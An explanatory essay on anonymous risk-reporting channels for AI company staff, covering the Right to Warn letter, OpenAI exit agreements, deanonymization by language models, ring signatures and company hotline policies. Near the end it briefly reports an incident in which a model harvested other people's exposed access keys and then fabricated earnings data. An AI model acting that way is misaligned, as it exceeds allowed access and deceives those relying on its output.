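# Anonymous channels for AI employees to report risks: the second principle of the Right to Warn letter

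## What the letter asked for and why

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter about how hard it is for employees in their industry to report wrongdoing or danger. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles on criticism and risk reporting. Under the second principle, companies would provide an anonymous channel for staff to raise concerns about risk with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organization.

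The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how serious the risks are. In 2024 the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Because the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, the signatories did not expect them to volunteer it. That left employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements barred them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves.

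### The OpenAI exit agreements

OpenAI's exit paperwork brought the problem into the open that spring. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 after two years on the company's governance and safety teams. OpenAI asked him to sign a non-disparagement clause, which would have barred him from criticizing the company. *OpenAI #8*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints Kokotajlo's later statement that if he refused, in 60 days he would lose his vested equity, the stake in the company he had already earned. He still refused to sign. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which advises insiders at AI companies, reports in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and that news outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million.

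On May 17 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the agreement barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Her follow-up story, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, reported that in two cases OpenAI had given people seven days to sign. When one man declined and looked for a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him it could prevent him from selling it.

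Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized and wrote that he had not known about the provision. But Vox soon found from leaked documents that he had signed some of the papers that allowed the company to take equity back, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. On May 23, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the non-disparagement clause unless it bound both sides, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). This did not reassure Mowshowitz, who pointed out in *OpenAI Fallout* that the company had written only that it did not "intend" to enforce the terms, and that it still controlled the sales that let staff cash out their shares.

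The reversal also left the confidentiality agreements in place. Kokotajlo was still bound by one from when he joined. A former employee could now call OpenAI reckless without being free to say what he had seen there that made him think so.

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, approached Kokotajlo after the Vox story and represented the group for free. Kokotajlo organized the group with Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee. Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the text. Two former OpenAI employees and all four who still worked there withheld their names. The only current employee of either company to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who wrote that he had nothing to warn about at his present or past employers. He wanted to make clear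 that the demand applied to every frontier company.

Mowshowitz thinks the pattern of names is telling, though he grants that the signatories were a small share of everyone who had worked at OpenAI. The pattern is suggestive evidence at best. The six anonymous signatories did not individually explain why they withheld their names; the letter says only that "some of us reasonably fear various forms of retaliation".

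### Four principles and a gap in the law

Under the four principles, a company commits to:

1. neither make nor enforce agreements that bar criticism over risk, nor punish such criticism through anyone's vested equity or similar benefits;
2. facilitate a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organization;
3. support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can raise concerns with those recipients or with the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
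4. not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories asked companies for promises in 2024 because they thought existing whistleblower law was not enough. They argued that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, legal researchers Bullock and Arnold (2025) use a hypothetical to show a gap in whistleblower protection. A company's routine internal test finds that a user who gets around its new model's safeguards can have it plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds protections that its own staff consider easy to defeat, releases the model and publicly misdescribes the test results. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether the company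 has broken the law. When they wrote, the most important whistleblower statute for frontier AI companies was California's, which protected only reports of legal violations. An employee fired for taking the test results to a government agency in confidence might therefore have had no remedy.

The same gap exists for a company's voluntary promises. Jacob Hilton, a signatory who had left OpenAI, gave the example of its Preparedness Framework, the company's published plan for handling dangerous capabilities. He thought the plan was thorough, but argued that if a team does not get enough time to carry it out, its members can complain only to the company that set the deadline.

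A person in that position can be protected by anonymity, confidentiality or a law against retaliation. The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who sent it, while the recipient of a confidential report knows but promises not to tell others. Anti-retaliation law bans punishing someone for a report, whether or not the report carries a name. Bullock and Arnold are arguing for this legal protection, which later bills have extended to some dangers that break no law. It mostly helps after a company has fired an employee, who then sues and has a court decide whether the report was the reason. Anonymity helps earlier, because a company cannot single out a person it cannot identify, though it can guess. Neither protection replaces the other. William Saunders, a signatory who had spent three years at OpenAI, told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that insiders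 need "a clear point of contact, and legal protections".

Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal from OpenAI illustrates the risk of reporting under one's own name. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, Aschenbrenner shared a memo about weak security with the board and received an official warning for it. When OpenAI later fired him, someone there told him the memo was why he was fired rather than warned again. The company's official reason was that he had leaked information. More than a week after Aschenbrenner gave his account, Mowshowitz had seen no reply to it from OpenAI. Anonymity might not have protected Aschenbrenner, because he had apparently raised the memo inside the company before he sent it to the board.

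### The second principle, phrase by phrase

The signatories state the second principle in a single clause. Saunders's commentary on all four principles fills in some of what the clause leaves open. He calls them "principles, not laws" and says they need more detail before anyone can implement them. His test is whether employees and the public can tell if a company broadly respects them.

The company only has to "facilitate" a process, not run one. It could pay an outside body to operate the channel, or agree not to obstruct it, and still keep to the wording.

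The process has to be "verifiably anonymous", which is the difficult part. Neither the letter nor Saunders defines the phrase, but the natural reading is that people can check the anonymity without trusting the company. Any company can say that its web form records no names, but an employee looking at the form can't tell whether that is true. Saunders comes close to this reading in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, where he writes that concerns need handling in a way that "doesn't require trusting the company" and calls trust "a poor way to relate to any corporation".

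The channel is for "current and former employees". Six of the seven people who signed by name had already left their companies, so the inclusion of former employees was deliberate. A form that requires a company login would shut them out. The wording does not mention contractors or outside testers.

Saunders defines a "risk-related concern" as an argument that a system is causing harm now or could cause it in the future. The definition sets no minimum severity and does not require that a law was broken. It covers every danger the signatories list, from entrenched inequality to human extinction, and Hilton stressed that they had no single kind of harm in mind. It does not cover an employee who fills in the whistleblower form with intellectual property unrelated to any concern, hoping it will leak, which is one of Saunders's examples of misuse.

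Saunders allows employees to share trade secrets through the anonymous channel when a concern depends on them, but not in the open criticism covered by the third principle. The second principle is therefore the only way, short of going public, that an employee could show an outsider the technical details behind a warning.

Under the second principle, anonymous concerns would go to the board, regulators and "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". The third principle lists the same bodies plus the public, but joins them with "or" instead of "and". Saunders takes the "and" seriously. He wants each concern to reach people outside the company at the same time as the board, so that someone without a conflict of interest can evaluate it. He argues that company leaders have an incentive to minimize or silence problems.

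Saunders's commentary is slightly narrower than the letter because he introduces the independent organization for cases where no regulator exists or the regulators lack the expertise, while the signatories ask for it without conditions. He says the organization should have no incentive from the company to play problems down, and should have a duty to protect what it learns. Ideally, it would also have enough standing to tell the public that it had received several concerns about a company and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly, without giving the details.

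In Saunders's example of a good process, staff at an imaginary company called AICorp can report anonymously and simultaneously to every board member, to an employee of a relevant regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission, and to a technically trained employee of a government body that has expertise but no regulatory power. The last is his example of an independent organization, so he evidently means independent of the company, not of the state. His bad example is a whistleblower phone line to a single director, who has a stake in the company's reputation and can keep an embarrassing concern quiet. The director can also tell who is calling, so the caller has confidentiality at most, not anonymity.

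### The bargain with the fourth principle

The second principle is also tied to the fourth, which asks companies not to retaliate against staff who share confidential information publicly after other processes have failed. In return, the signatories accept that once an "adequate" anonymous process for reporting to all three recipients exists, staff should use it first. Until then, staff should "retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

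This gives a company a reason to build the channel, because employees would then try it before calling a reporter. But that commitment applies only if the channel is "adequate", and the signatories neither define the word nor say who decides. Under a strict reading, a hotline that reaches only the board does not oblige employees to use it before going to the press.

Saunders illustrates the trade with a hypothetical company, AICorp, which gives itself 30 days to tell an anonymous reporter how it will address a concern. An employee named Eve reports a concern and hears nothing within that time. She then talks to a journalist, keeping the confidential details to a minimum. In a contrasting bad example, Eve ignores a working channel and posts a rant containing intellectual property on Twitter.

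### Joshua Achiam's objection

Android Authority's *AI insiders call for for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024) reported that OpenAI answered the letter by citing its safety record, an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new Safety and Security Committee, and that it warned of disclosures to "bad actors". Google DeepMind had not commented publicly when TIME covered the letter, and did not respond to the magazine's questions.

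The most detailed criticism came from Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who shared the signatories' concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. He agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form, but he thought this letter was a serious error. Mowshowitz quotes his reasons at length.

Achiam's first reason was that disclosing confidential material from a frontier laboratory can do harm, even when the intentions are good. He read the letter as giving safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will, based on their own judgement". He thought a narrower request, about discussing risk without revealing confidential material, would have been enough.

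He also worried about trust. He wrote that staff at these companies had long talked about AGI risk in public with their leaders' support, on the one condition that nobody share confidential information. If staff broke that condition, he feared, product teams would stop inviting safety people to sensitive meetings, because a safety colleague might block a launch or talk about it afterwards.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that product staff had sought out her view on ethical concerns before launches, even though they knew it could delay or stop a launch. She said they did not want to launch with a serious problem and trusted her to be reasonable. Her reply is a good answer to the worry about scuttled launches, but it does less to address the worry about talking afterwards, because she was describing objections she made inside the company. She added that Anthropic had an anonymous hotline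 for concerns about compliance with its safety policy, which she thought was good.

Saunders's commentary does not mention Achiam, but Mowshowitz points to it as an explanation of what the letter was for. It weakens the "carte blanche" reading, because Eve goes public only after the channel has failed her, and even then she holds back what she can. Saunders also rejects the premise that a company's goodwill is a sound basis for safety, and Achiam's later experience gives that some support. In October 2025, when he was OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Achiam joined a public dispute over the company's treatment of its critics. He opened with the words "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career", according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). That wording suggests he was not sure that only one red line existed.

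Mowshowitz took a middle position. He considered the first three principles uncontroversial and thought the fourth went too far, though not nearly as far as Achiam claimed. He argued that no promise not to retaliate would be credible and that the standing threat of disclosure would do a lot of damage. He would at least protect whistleblowers from lawsuits and blacklisting. Beyond that, he would rely on employees' consciences to make them break the rule and accept the consequences if things were bad enough. But he also understood why the signatories had wanted the fourth principle, since companies, or at least OpenAI, were unlikely to build a working channel unless failing to do so hurt them.

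Most of Achiam's objection applies to the fourth principle, because disclosure at will, on one's own judgement, describes going to the press rather than reporting to a director or a regulator. Two parts of the objection also apply to the second principle. His narrower alternative, discussion without confidential material, would make the anonymous channel much less useful, because the concerns that most need one are those an employee cannot explain without such material. The danger he describes is smaller when the recipient is an expert body with a duty of secrecy, but it remains, since someone could steal or leak the secrets that body holds.

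The argument about trust also applies here, though Achiam did not spell out how. If anyone in a meeting can report it anonymously, the others cannot know whom to leave out next time, and a nervous manager may invite fewer people. It is hard to say how much harm this would do, but Askell's experience suggests it is tolerable where staff already expect their colleagues to object in good faith.

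## How a reporting channel can be made verifiably anonymous

Six of the thirteen signatories of the Right to Warn letter are listed as "Anonymous". Readers had to trust that these six had worked at OpenAI, and the six had to trust whoever knew their names to keep quiet. To deal with both problems, any anonymous channel has to assure the sender that nobody can identify them and assure the recipient that the sender is a real insider and not, say, a rival company.

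"Verifiably anonymous" could refer to the sender's check or the recipient's, and *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* does not specify which. Saunders means the sender's check. But the recipient's check matters a great deal to an independent expert body, which has no staff list and must decide whether an unsigned warning deserves weeks of work. Satisfying both is hard because the usual proofs of employment, such as a work email address or a company login, also reveal the employee's name.

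### Where a report can give its sender away

Suppose Chloe, an engineer at an AI company with 2,000 staff, learns that a new model failed a safety test and that her managers will leave the result out of their briefing to the board. She decides to report this anonymously.

An employee who reports a risk from her work laptop may already have lost her anonymity. Security software on company machines can record which files she opened, what she copied and which sites she visited, and AI companies have good reason to run it because their models are worth stealing. A personal phone on the office network still leaves a record of the sites it contacted. Even if she writes at home on her own computer, the company may have a log of everyone who opened the test result she is reporting.

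Attachments can also reveal who sent them. A document can carry the name of the account that created it, and a company hunting for leaks can give each reader a slightly different copy. Chloe could write out the facts in her own words instead, but then the recipient would have less to check.

The wording of Chloe's report can also help identify her, and AI has made this much easier. In an experiment in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), language models were asked to pick the author of an anonymized scientific text from a few candidates in the same specialty. They were right 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers. An employer comparing her report with years of her internal messages would have far more text to work with.

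Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI agents could identify people without a list of candidates. They gave an agent summaries of what 338 users of the forum Hacker News had posted, with names and links removed. The agent searched the web and correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had all publicly linked their accounts to their real identities, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to hide. Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists and, after checking the matches themselves, judged that it had identified 9.

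Rewording a report makes its author harder to identify by writing style. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that looks for an author's habits, such as favorite jargon or odd sentence structure, and recommends changes that hide them. But if Chloe rewords her report with her employer's model on a work account, she may leave a draft in the employer's logs. Rewording also doesn't remove the facts about a person's work that Lermen and colleagues' agent searched for.

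Those facts are the hardest leak to prevent. A report's *anonymity set* is the group of people who could have sent it, as far as its recipient can tell. If Chloe writes only that her company is careless about safety, any of the 2,000 staff could be the author, and a manager guessing at random has a 0.05% chance of picking her. If she mentions the failed test, the set shrinks to the 40 people with access to the result, and the chance rises to 2.5%. If she repeats what her manager said about it in a meeting, the set shrinks to the 8 people who were there, and the chance rises to 12.5%. That figure assumes all 8 are equally likely to be the author, but if Chloe was the one who argued for telling the board, her manager has reason to suspect her more than the others.

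No software can make this set larger. The remark from the meeting is also her only evidence that managers left the result out on purpose, so the recipient most needs the detail that exposes her. Follow-up questions can expose her too. If an investigator asks when she saw the result and who else was in the room, each answer makes her easier to identify.

An investigation can expose an employee who reports a risk, even if nobody at the company sees the report. In *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, Richter and Kusner (2026) consider an employee who writes to an independent auditor, which then visits the company. If only a few people knew the relevant facts, the timing of the visit can make them suspects. Richter and Kusner propose making some audits random, so that a visit no longer proves that anyone reported anything.

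A number, δ, measures the protection. Whatever rule a company uses to infer from the pattern of audits that a particular report exists, the probability that it detects a real report can exceed the probability that it raises a false alarm by at most δ. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that Chloe has reported. If δ is 0.1, watching the audits can raise its chance of guessing correctly from 50% to at most 55%.

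The obvious method is to audit at random some of the time and otherwise choose the company with the most reports. Richter and Kusner proved that this is barely better than ignoring the reports. With five companies and a δ of 0.1, the auditor has to choose at random at least 87.5% of the time. It therefore picks the company with the most reports in at most 30% of audits, compared with 20% if it always chose at random. Their own method, which adds random noise to a running count of the reports about each company, did much better in simulations. But it works well only when one company has clearly more reports than the others, which may never happen with a handful of AI developers and a few reports about each. It also hides only the reason for the visit. Once the auditors ask to see one particular test, the company can again narrow its search for the reporter to its list of 40 people.

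### Whom the sender still has to trust

Companies commonly use an outside hotline firm, which gives the sender a case number and a password to a mailbox where the company can leave questions and the sender can answer them. This is better than Saunders's phone line to a single director who can tell who is calling. It also lets the company keep an unnamed sender informed. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that SB 53, California's 2025 AI safety law, requires large developers to give such updates every month. But Chloe cannot see what the firm records, and her employer is the firm's customer, so she has to trust the contract between them.

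Some systems that use pseudonyms offer less than this. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) sets out a policy under which an institution replaces the reporter's name with a pseudonym and stores the link between the two in a protected vault. Designated investigators can open the vault, so the report is confidential rather than anonymous. The system logs each time they open it, which may deter snooping but cannot undo it.

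A drop box reached through Tor requires less trust. Tor is a free network that passes internet traffic through a chain of relays, so that no single relay can link the sender to the destination. SecureDrop, which many newsrooms use, and GlobaLeaks are open-source programs for receiving reports this way. Each gives the sender a code for returning to the conversation. Anyone can inspect the programs, though Chloe cannot confirm that a given server runs the published version. This matters less because Tor hides her internet address even from a dishonest server. Such a drop box comes closest to anonymity that a sender can check without trusting the company.

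A drop box reached through Tor doesn't protect an employee whose laptop is monitored, and using Tor on an office network may itself stand out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a paper about detecting breaches of possible AI treaties, suggests Tor for employees who are not closely watched, but the people who work most closely with a company's most sensitive models may be. A drop box also accepts messages from anyone, so the recipient still can't tell whether the sender works where they claim to.

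A lawyer can solve that problem. Chloe shows her lawyer her employment contract, and the lawyer tells the regulator that the client is a current employee with direct knowledge of the test. The lawyer does not give the regulator her name and has a professional duty to keep it secret. Before she sends any details, the lawyer can also warn her which ones would identify her. But the lawyer knows who she is, so she depends on the lawyer's discretion and computer security. The regulator has to take the lawyer's word about her. Lawyers also cost money, unless one offers to work for free, as Lessig did for the letter's signatories.

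*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) addresses a different fear, that of being the only one to speak up. Its main example is sexual harassment. A victim deposits a complaint with a trusted intermediary, who forwards it only after a set number of other complaints about the same person have arrived. Victims don't know whether other complaints are already waiting when they deposit theirs. The escrow makes it less frightening to go first. It also makes matching complaints more convincing, because later accusers can't copy a complaint they haven't seen, unless the accusers colluded.

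Ayres and Unkovic propose escrows for corporate whistleblowing too, though they consider university harassment cases a particularly strong candidate. They expect escrows to work best where people underreport and more than one person knows of the wrongdoing, as in Chloe's meeting of eight. If a colleague also deposits a report, the board receives two accounts that support each other. But if the board knows that two of the eight sent reports, the chance that any given attendee is a sender doubles from one in eight to one in four.

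Delay is a bigger problem. Some deposits are never matched, so Ayres and Unkovic would let people withdraw theirs and complain alone. The wait could matter much more with a dangerous model than with most workplace complaints, since the company might release the model while the only warning is in escrow. Matching is also harder. Two complaints about one professor obviously belong together, but two engineers may describe the same flaw in a model so differently that the intermediary needs technical expertise to match them. Chloe also has to trust the intermediary not to leak the reports while it holds them.

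### Ring signatures

Cryptography can prove to a recipient that a sender is an insider without anyone vouching for them. *How to Leak a Secret*, a 2001 paper by the cryptographers Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, imagines a cabinet member, Bob, who wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. An ordinary digital signature would reveal Bob's name. If he sent the message through a service that strips out his identity, the journalist would have no reason to believe it came from the cabinet. An older technique, the group signature, lets members sign on behalf of a group, but a manager can unmask them, and the prime minister may control the manager.

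Their solution was the ring signature. It relies on each possible signer having a pair of keys. The public key defines a calculation that anyone can do in one direction, and only the holder of the matching secret key can do it in reverse. Suppose Chloe wants to prove that her report came from one of four employees: Ana, Ben, herself or Dev. She needs the report, all four public keys and her own secret key. She then does the following:

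1. She runs the text through a public hash function, which turns it into a short string. Changing a single comma would give a different string. This string is the key to a cipher, E, which scrambles data and can also unscramble it.
2. She picks a random starting value, v.
3. She picks random numbers x₁, x₂ and x₄ for Ana, Ben and Dev, and runs each through that person's public calculation to get y₁, y₂ and y₄. The three do not have to agree, or even know.
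4. She finds the one value of y₃ that makes this equation true:

   E(y₄ ⊕ E(y₃ ⊕ E(y₂ ⊕ E(y₁ ⊕ v)))) = v

The symbol ⊕ combines two strings of bits in a way that is easy to undo. Chloe works forward from the v on the inside, through y₁ and y₂, and backward from the v on the right, through y₄. The missing y₃ is the value that connects these two results. She uses her secret key to run her own calculation in reverse and find the x₃ that produces y₃. She then sends the report with the four public keys, v, and x₁ to x₄.

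The recipient runs each x through the matching public calculation to get the four y values, hashes the report to get the cipher key, and checks that the equation holds. The chain starts at v and must end at v, which is where the ring gets its name. A stranger could pick all four x values at random, but the chain would then end somewhere else, and making it return to v takes a secret key. A valid signature therefore proves that someone holding one of the four secret keys signed exactly this text.

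The signature does not show which of the four people signed. Chloe calculated x₃ and picked the other three values at random, but all four look equally random. Every solution of the equation is equally likely whoever signs, so even someone with unlimited computing power can do no better than a one-in-four guess. If somebody broke the underlying encryption years later, they could forge new signatures but still could not identify Chloe from the old one.

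Rivest and colleagues considered the scheme practical for rings of hundreds of people. A signature covering all 2,000 of Chloe's colleagues, with common 2,048-bit keys, would take up about a megabyte, which is no obstacle today. Getting the keys is harder, because the recipient needs a trustworthy list of which public key belongs to which employee. The company is the obvious source, but it could leave out former employees, whom the second principle also covers.

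A ring signature doesn't hide identifying details in Chloe's report. If she quotes the meeting, her anonymity set is still 8, even if she signs with a ring of all 2,000 staff. If she uses the ring of four and was the only one of them at the meeting, it is 1. The signature also doesn't show that the report is true. Because nobody can link two signatures by the same person, one employee could send five reports and look like five employees, which would defeat an escrow that waits for a second sender.

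Rivest and colleagues describe a variation that lets the signer prove authorship later, by generating the other members' random numbers from a seed and keeping the seed. Chloe might need this if her employer fired her and she had to show a court that she had made the report, though with this method her anonymity would no longer hold against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Naor's *Deniable Ring Authentication* presents a version that convinces the recipient but gives them no proof to show anyone else. This would suit a sender who is afraid the recipient will pass the message on, but it would be a poor choice for an expert body that may need to persuade a regulator.

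Rivest and colleagues have Bob send his signed message through an anonymizing service, and Chloe could send hers through a Tor drop box. The signature and the drop box together come close to meeting both meanings of "verifiably", and neither requires trust in a hotline firm or a lawyer. The remaining risks to her anonymity are mostly in Chloe's control, since they come from the device she uses, how she writes and how much she tells.

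### Are anonymous reports worth having?

A common objection to anonymous reporting is that people who do not have to stand behind their claims will make false ones or ones too vague to test. Other industries have data on this. *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), from the hotline vendor NAVEX, covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. In the median organization, 55% of reports were anonymous. Investigators confirmed at least part of 34% of the anonymous reports and 50% of the named ones, and the figures have changed little since 2023.

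Anonymous reports turn out to be wrong more often than named ones, but a third of them are confirmed, and there are many of them. If one employer had exactly these median rates, every 100 reports that investigators could settle would include about 19 confirmed anonymous reports and about 22 confirmed named ones. An employer that threw away unsigned reports would lose nearly half of the confirmed reports, unless the people who sent them were willing to give their names instead.

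Part of the gap probably comes from what people report anonymously. Only 7% of reports about imminent threats were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 83% of all reports about such threats. Of the reports about discrimination, which is often harder to prove, 40% were anonymous and 32% were confirmed. The closest category to Chloe's concern may be product quality and safety, where 18% of reports were anonymous and 69% were confirmed, though a faulty product is usually easier to demonstrate than a risk that has not yet materialized.

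How recipients treat reports may matter too. University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes research in which members of audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's accounts, found anonymous allegations less credible and often chose not to investigate them, even when the threat was very serious. They were especially likely to handle an allegation poorly when it threatened their own reputations. That is a good reason for the second principle to send the same report to people outside the company as well.

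The 34% figure is less reassuring than it looks because NAVEX leaves cases with "insufficient information" out of its confirmation rates, and the objection is mainly about reports too vague to test. Two-way contact is the obvious remedy, but in the median organization, senders came back to only 31% of anonymous reports, up from 26% a year earlier.

Some evidence suggests that companies also benefit from these systems. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarizes Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's study of internal reporting systems at more than 900 public US companies. Their data did not include names or the text of reports. An increase in employees' use of a system of one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less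 paid in settlements. They found no sign that greater use was associated with more reports to regulators.

Stubben and Welch argue that if more reports simply meant more wrongdoing, companies that used their reporting systems heavily would face more lawsuits, but they faced fewer. This is a fair point against managers who treat every report as bad news, but it does not prove that the reports prevented lawsuits. Good management may explain both the heavy use and the fewer lawsuits, because companies that used their systems heavily were also more profitable, and among larger companies the badly governed ones used theirs less. The study also does not separate the effect of anonymous reports from that of named ones.

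The evidence is much better on accounting and workplace complaints than on anything like a dangerous AI model. The objection about untestable reports may be weaker for some AI concerns than it is elsewhere. If Chloe writes that the model fails a particular test, an expert with access to the model can rerun the test without knowing who she is. But if she writes that her managers hid the result on purpose, somebody will have to question the eight people who were in the room.

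## Reports to the board: company hotlines and California's SB 53

Leopold Aschenbrenner linked his dismissal from OpenAI to a security memo he had sent the board, though the company said he had leaked information. Either way, colleagues who heard his account had reason to hesitate before writing to the board under their own names. An anonymous channel removes that worry, but it helps only if whoever receives the reports passes them on to the directors.

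### OpenAI's Integrity Line

OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, two months before the letter. OpenAI (2026) describes it as an option for employees who would rather not go to their manager, HR, Compliance or Legal. OpenAI (2024) published the rules for the line that October in a three-page Raising Concerns Policy. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), no other frontier AI company had yet published such a policy. OpenAI prohibited its staff from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who used the line anonymously.

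OpenAI handled reports according to their subject. It investigated alleged misconduct, meaning breaches of the law or of company policy, and sent "certain categories" of these reports directly to the board's audit committee, but it didn't list the categories. It treated objections to its strategy, research or product launches as disagreements with business decisions, and referred them to the teams in charge. An engineer's anonymous report that a launch was dangerous could therefore go to the team launching the product. A memo like Aschenbrenner's could have gone to the security team. OpenAI offered feedback case by case to people who gave their names, and promised none to anyone else.

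OpenAI (2026) issued a revised policy on January 12, 2026 that deals with safety separately. It now defines an "AI Safety Concern" as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. This is close to Saunders's definition of a risk-related concern, and neither requires that a law was broken. The policy's examples include failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework, the plan that worried Hilton.

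The Compliance team runs the line and reviews these concerns with subject experts. It can escalate a concern to senior leaders, to an internal Safety Advisory Group or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also conclude that the matter is a business decision and that the right people are making it. OpenAI says the review is meant to find out whether "the right decision makers" have enough information, and is not a formal investigation. Such a review could help Chloe, the engineer whose managers left a failed safety test out of their briefing to the board, but it would do little for someone who thought that fully informed directors had made a reckless choice.

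OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. AIWI counts these deadlines among the main improvements, but for a safety concern, OpenAI promises only to follow up and to tell the person when the review is over. Intentional breaches of its safety policies count as misconduct, so an employee who can allege intent gets a faster and more formal process.

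The 2026 policy drops the 2024 ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters. Instead, OpenAI states that it has "no way to access the metadata" that would identify one. If that is true, it protects the metadata better than a promise not to look. But a manager can still try to work out who wrote a report from its contents, which the 2024 rule would have forbidden. Staff also cannot check the claim about metadata, so the line is not verifiably anonymous.

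The policy also does not fully cover the people the letter had in mind. It applies to employees, interns and outside workers, but protects former employees only through an appendix for the European Union.

AIWI, which had sent OpenAI a critique of the 2024 policy, found that the new policy at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI told AIWI that it had already started the revision when the critique arrived. AIWI still objected that the new policy did not explain how independent Compliance was from executives, and that it gave employees no way to appeal to the Safety and Security Committee. The missing appeal is the more serious gap for the second principle, because if Compliance decides not to pass a concern on, the policy gives the reporter no other anonymous route to the board.

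AIWI advises insiders to see a lawyer before they use any company's channel for a serious concern. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people try their employer first, which makes the figure less alarming. Three-quarters of the people who won awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program had first reported internally, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. But people who report only internally have less legal protection, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty* that the retaliation ban in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, does not cover people who never go to the commission.

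### OpenAI's process for misbehaving models

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI added another internal route with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers cases in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee may flag a suspected case to the company's safety and alignment teams. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which often involve other companies, take longer. Security or legal obligations can delay the details. An employee who wants an incident disclosed but is overruled can take the matter to senior leadership.

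OpenAI published reports on six incidents along with the framework. In one, a model searched public code repositories for access keys that other people had accidentally exposed. When it still couldn't get the earnings data it needed, it made the data up.

The framework goes beyond the second principle in one respect, since a successful report ends in publication. But it is for reporting what a model did. Chloe could use it if the failed test showed the model misbehaving, but it has no obvious place for her complaint that managers hid the result. The final appeal is to management instead of the board, and Fried and Sabin describe no anonymous option.

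### What the other companies have published

AIWI has campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. One company, which AIWI did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. In January 2026 AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs. All three have disclosed that a policy exists. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said it keeps its policy private because the policy "only applies to xAI employees". This is a weak reason, since people deciding whether to work there would also want to read it.

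Anthropic has published part of its whistleblowing policy. In November 2025 it had no public version but planned to share more, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). The next month it released a policy on reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main set of safety commitments, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). This is narrower than the letter's request, because an employee may be most worried about a danger that the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't address.

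A private policy may be good, but outsiders cannot judge it. Google's record gives some reason for doubt, because according to AIWI the company ranked in the bottom three when researchers compared the whistleblowing systems of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands.

Employees can also be unfamiliar with their company's whistleblowing procedures. One insider told AIWI in an anonymous survey that it felt "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". A former insider said that managers would automatically learn who had taken the training on those procedures. AIWI is a campaigner and these are individual remarks, so they don't show how common the problem is. But they suggest that publishing a policy has a practical benefit, because employees can read it at home without leaving a record at work of their interest.

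### The internal process that SB 53 requires

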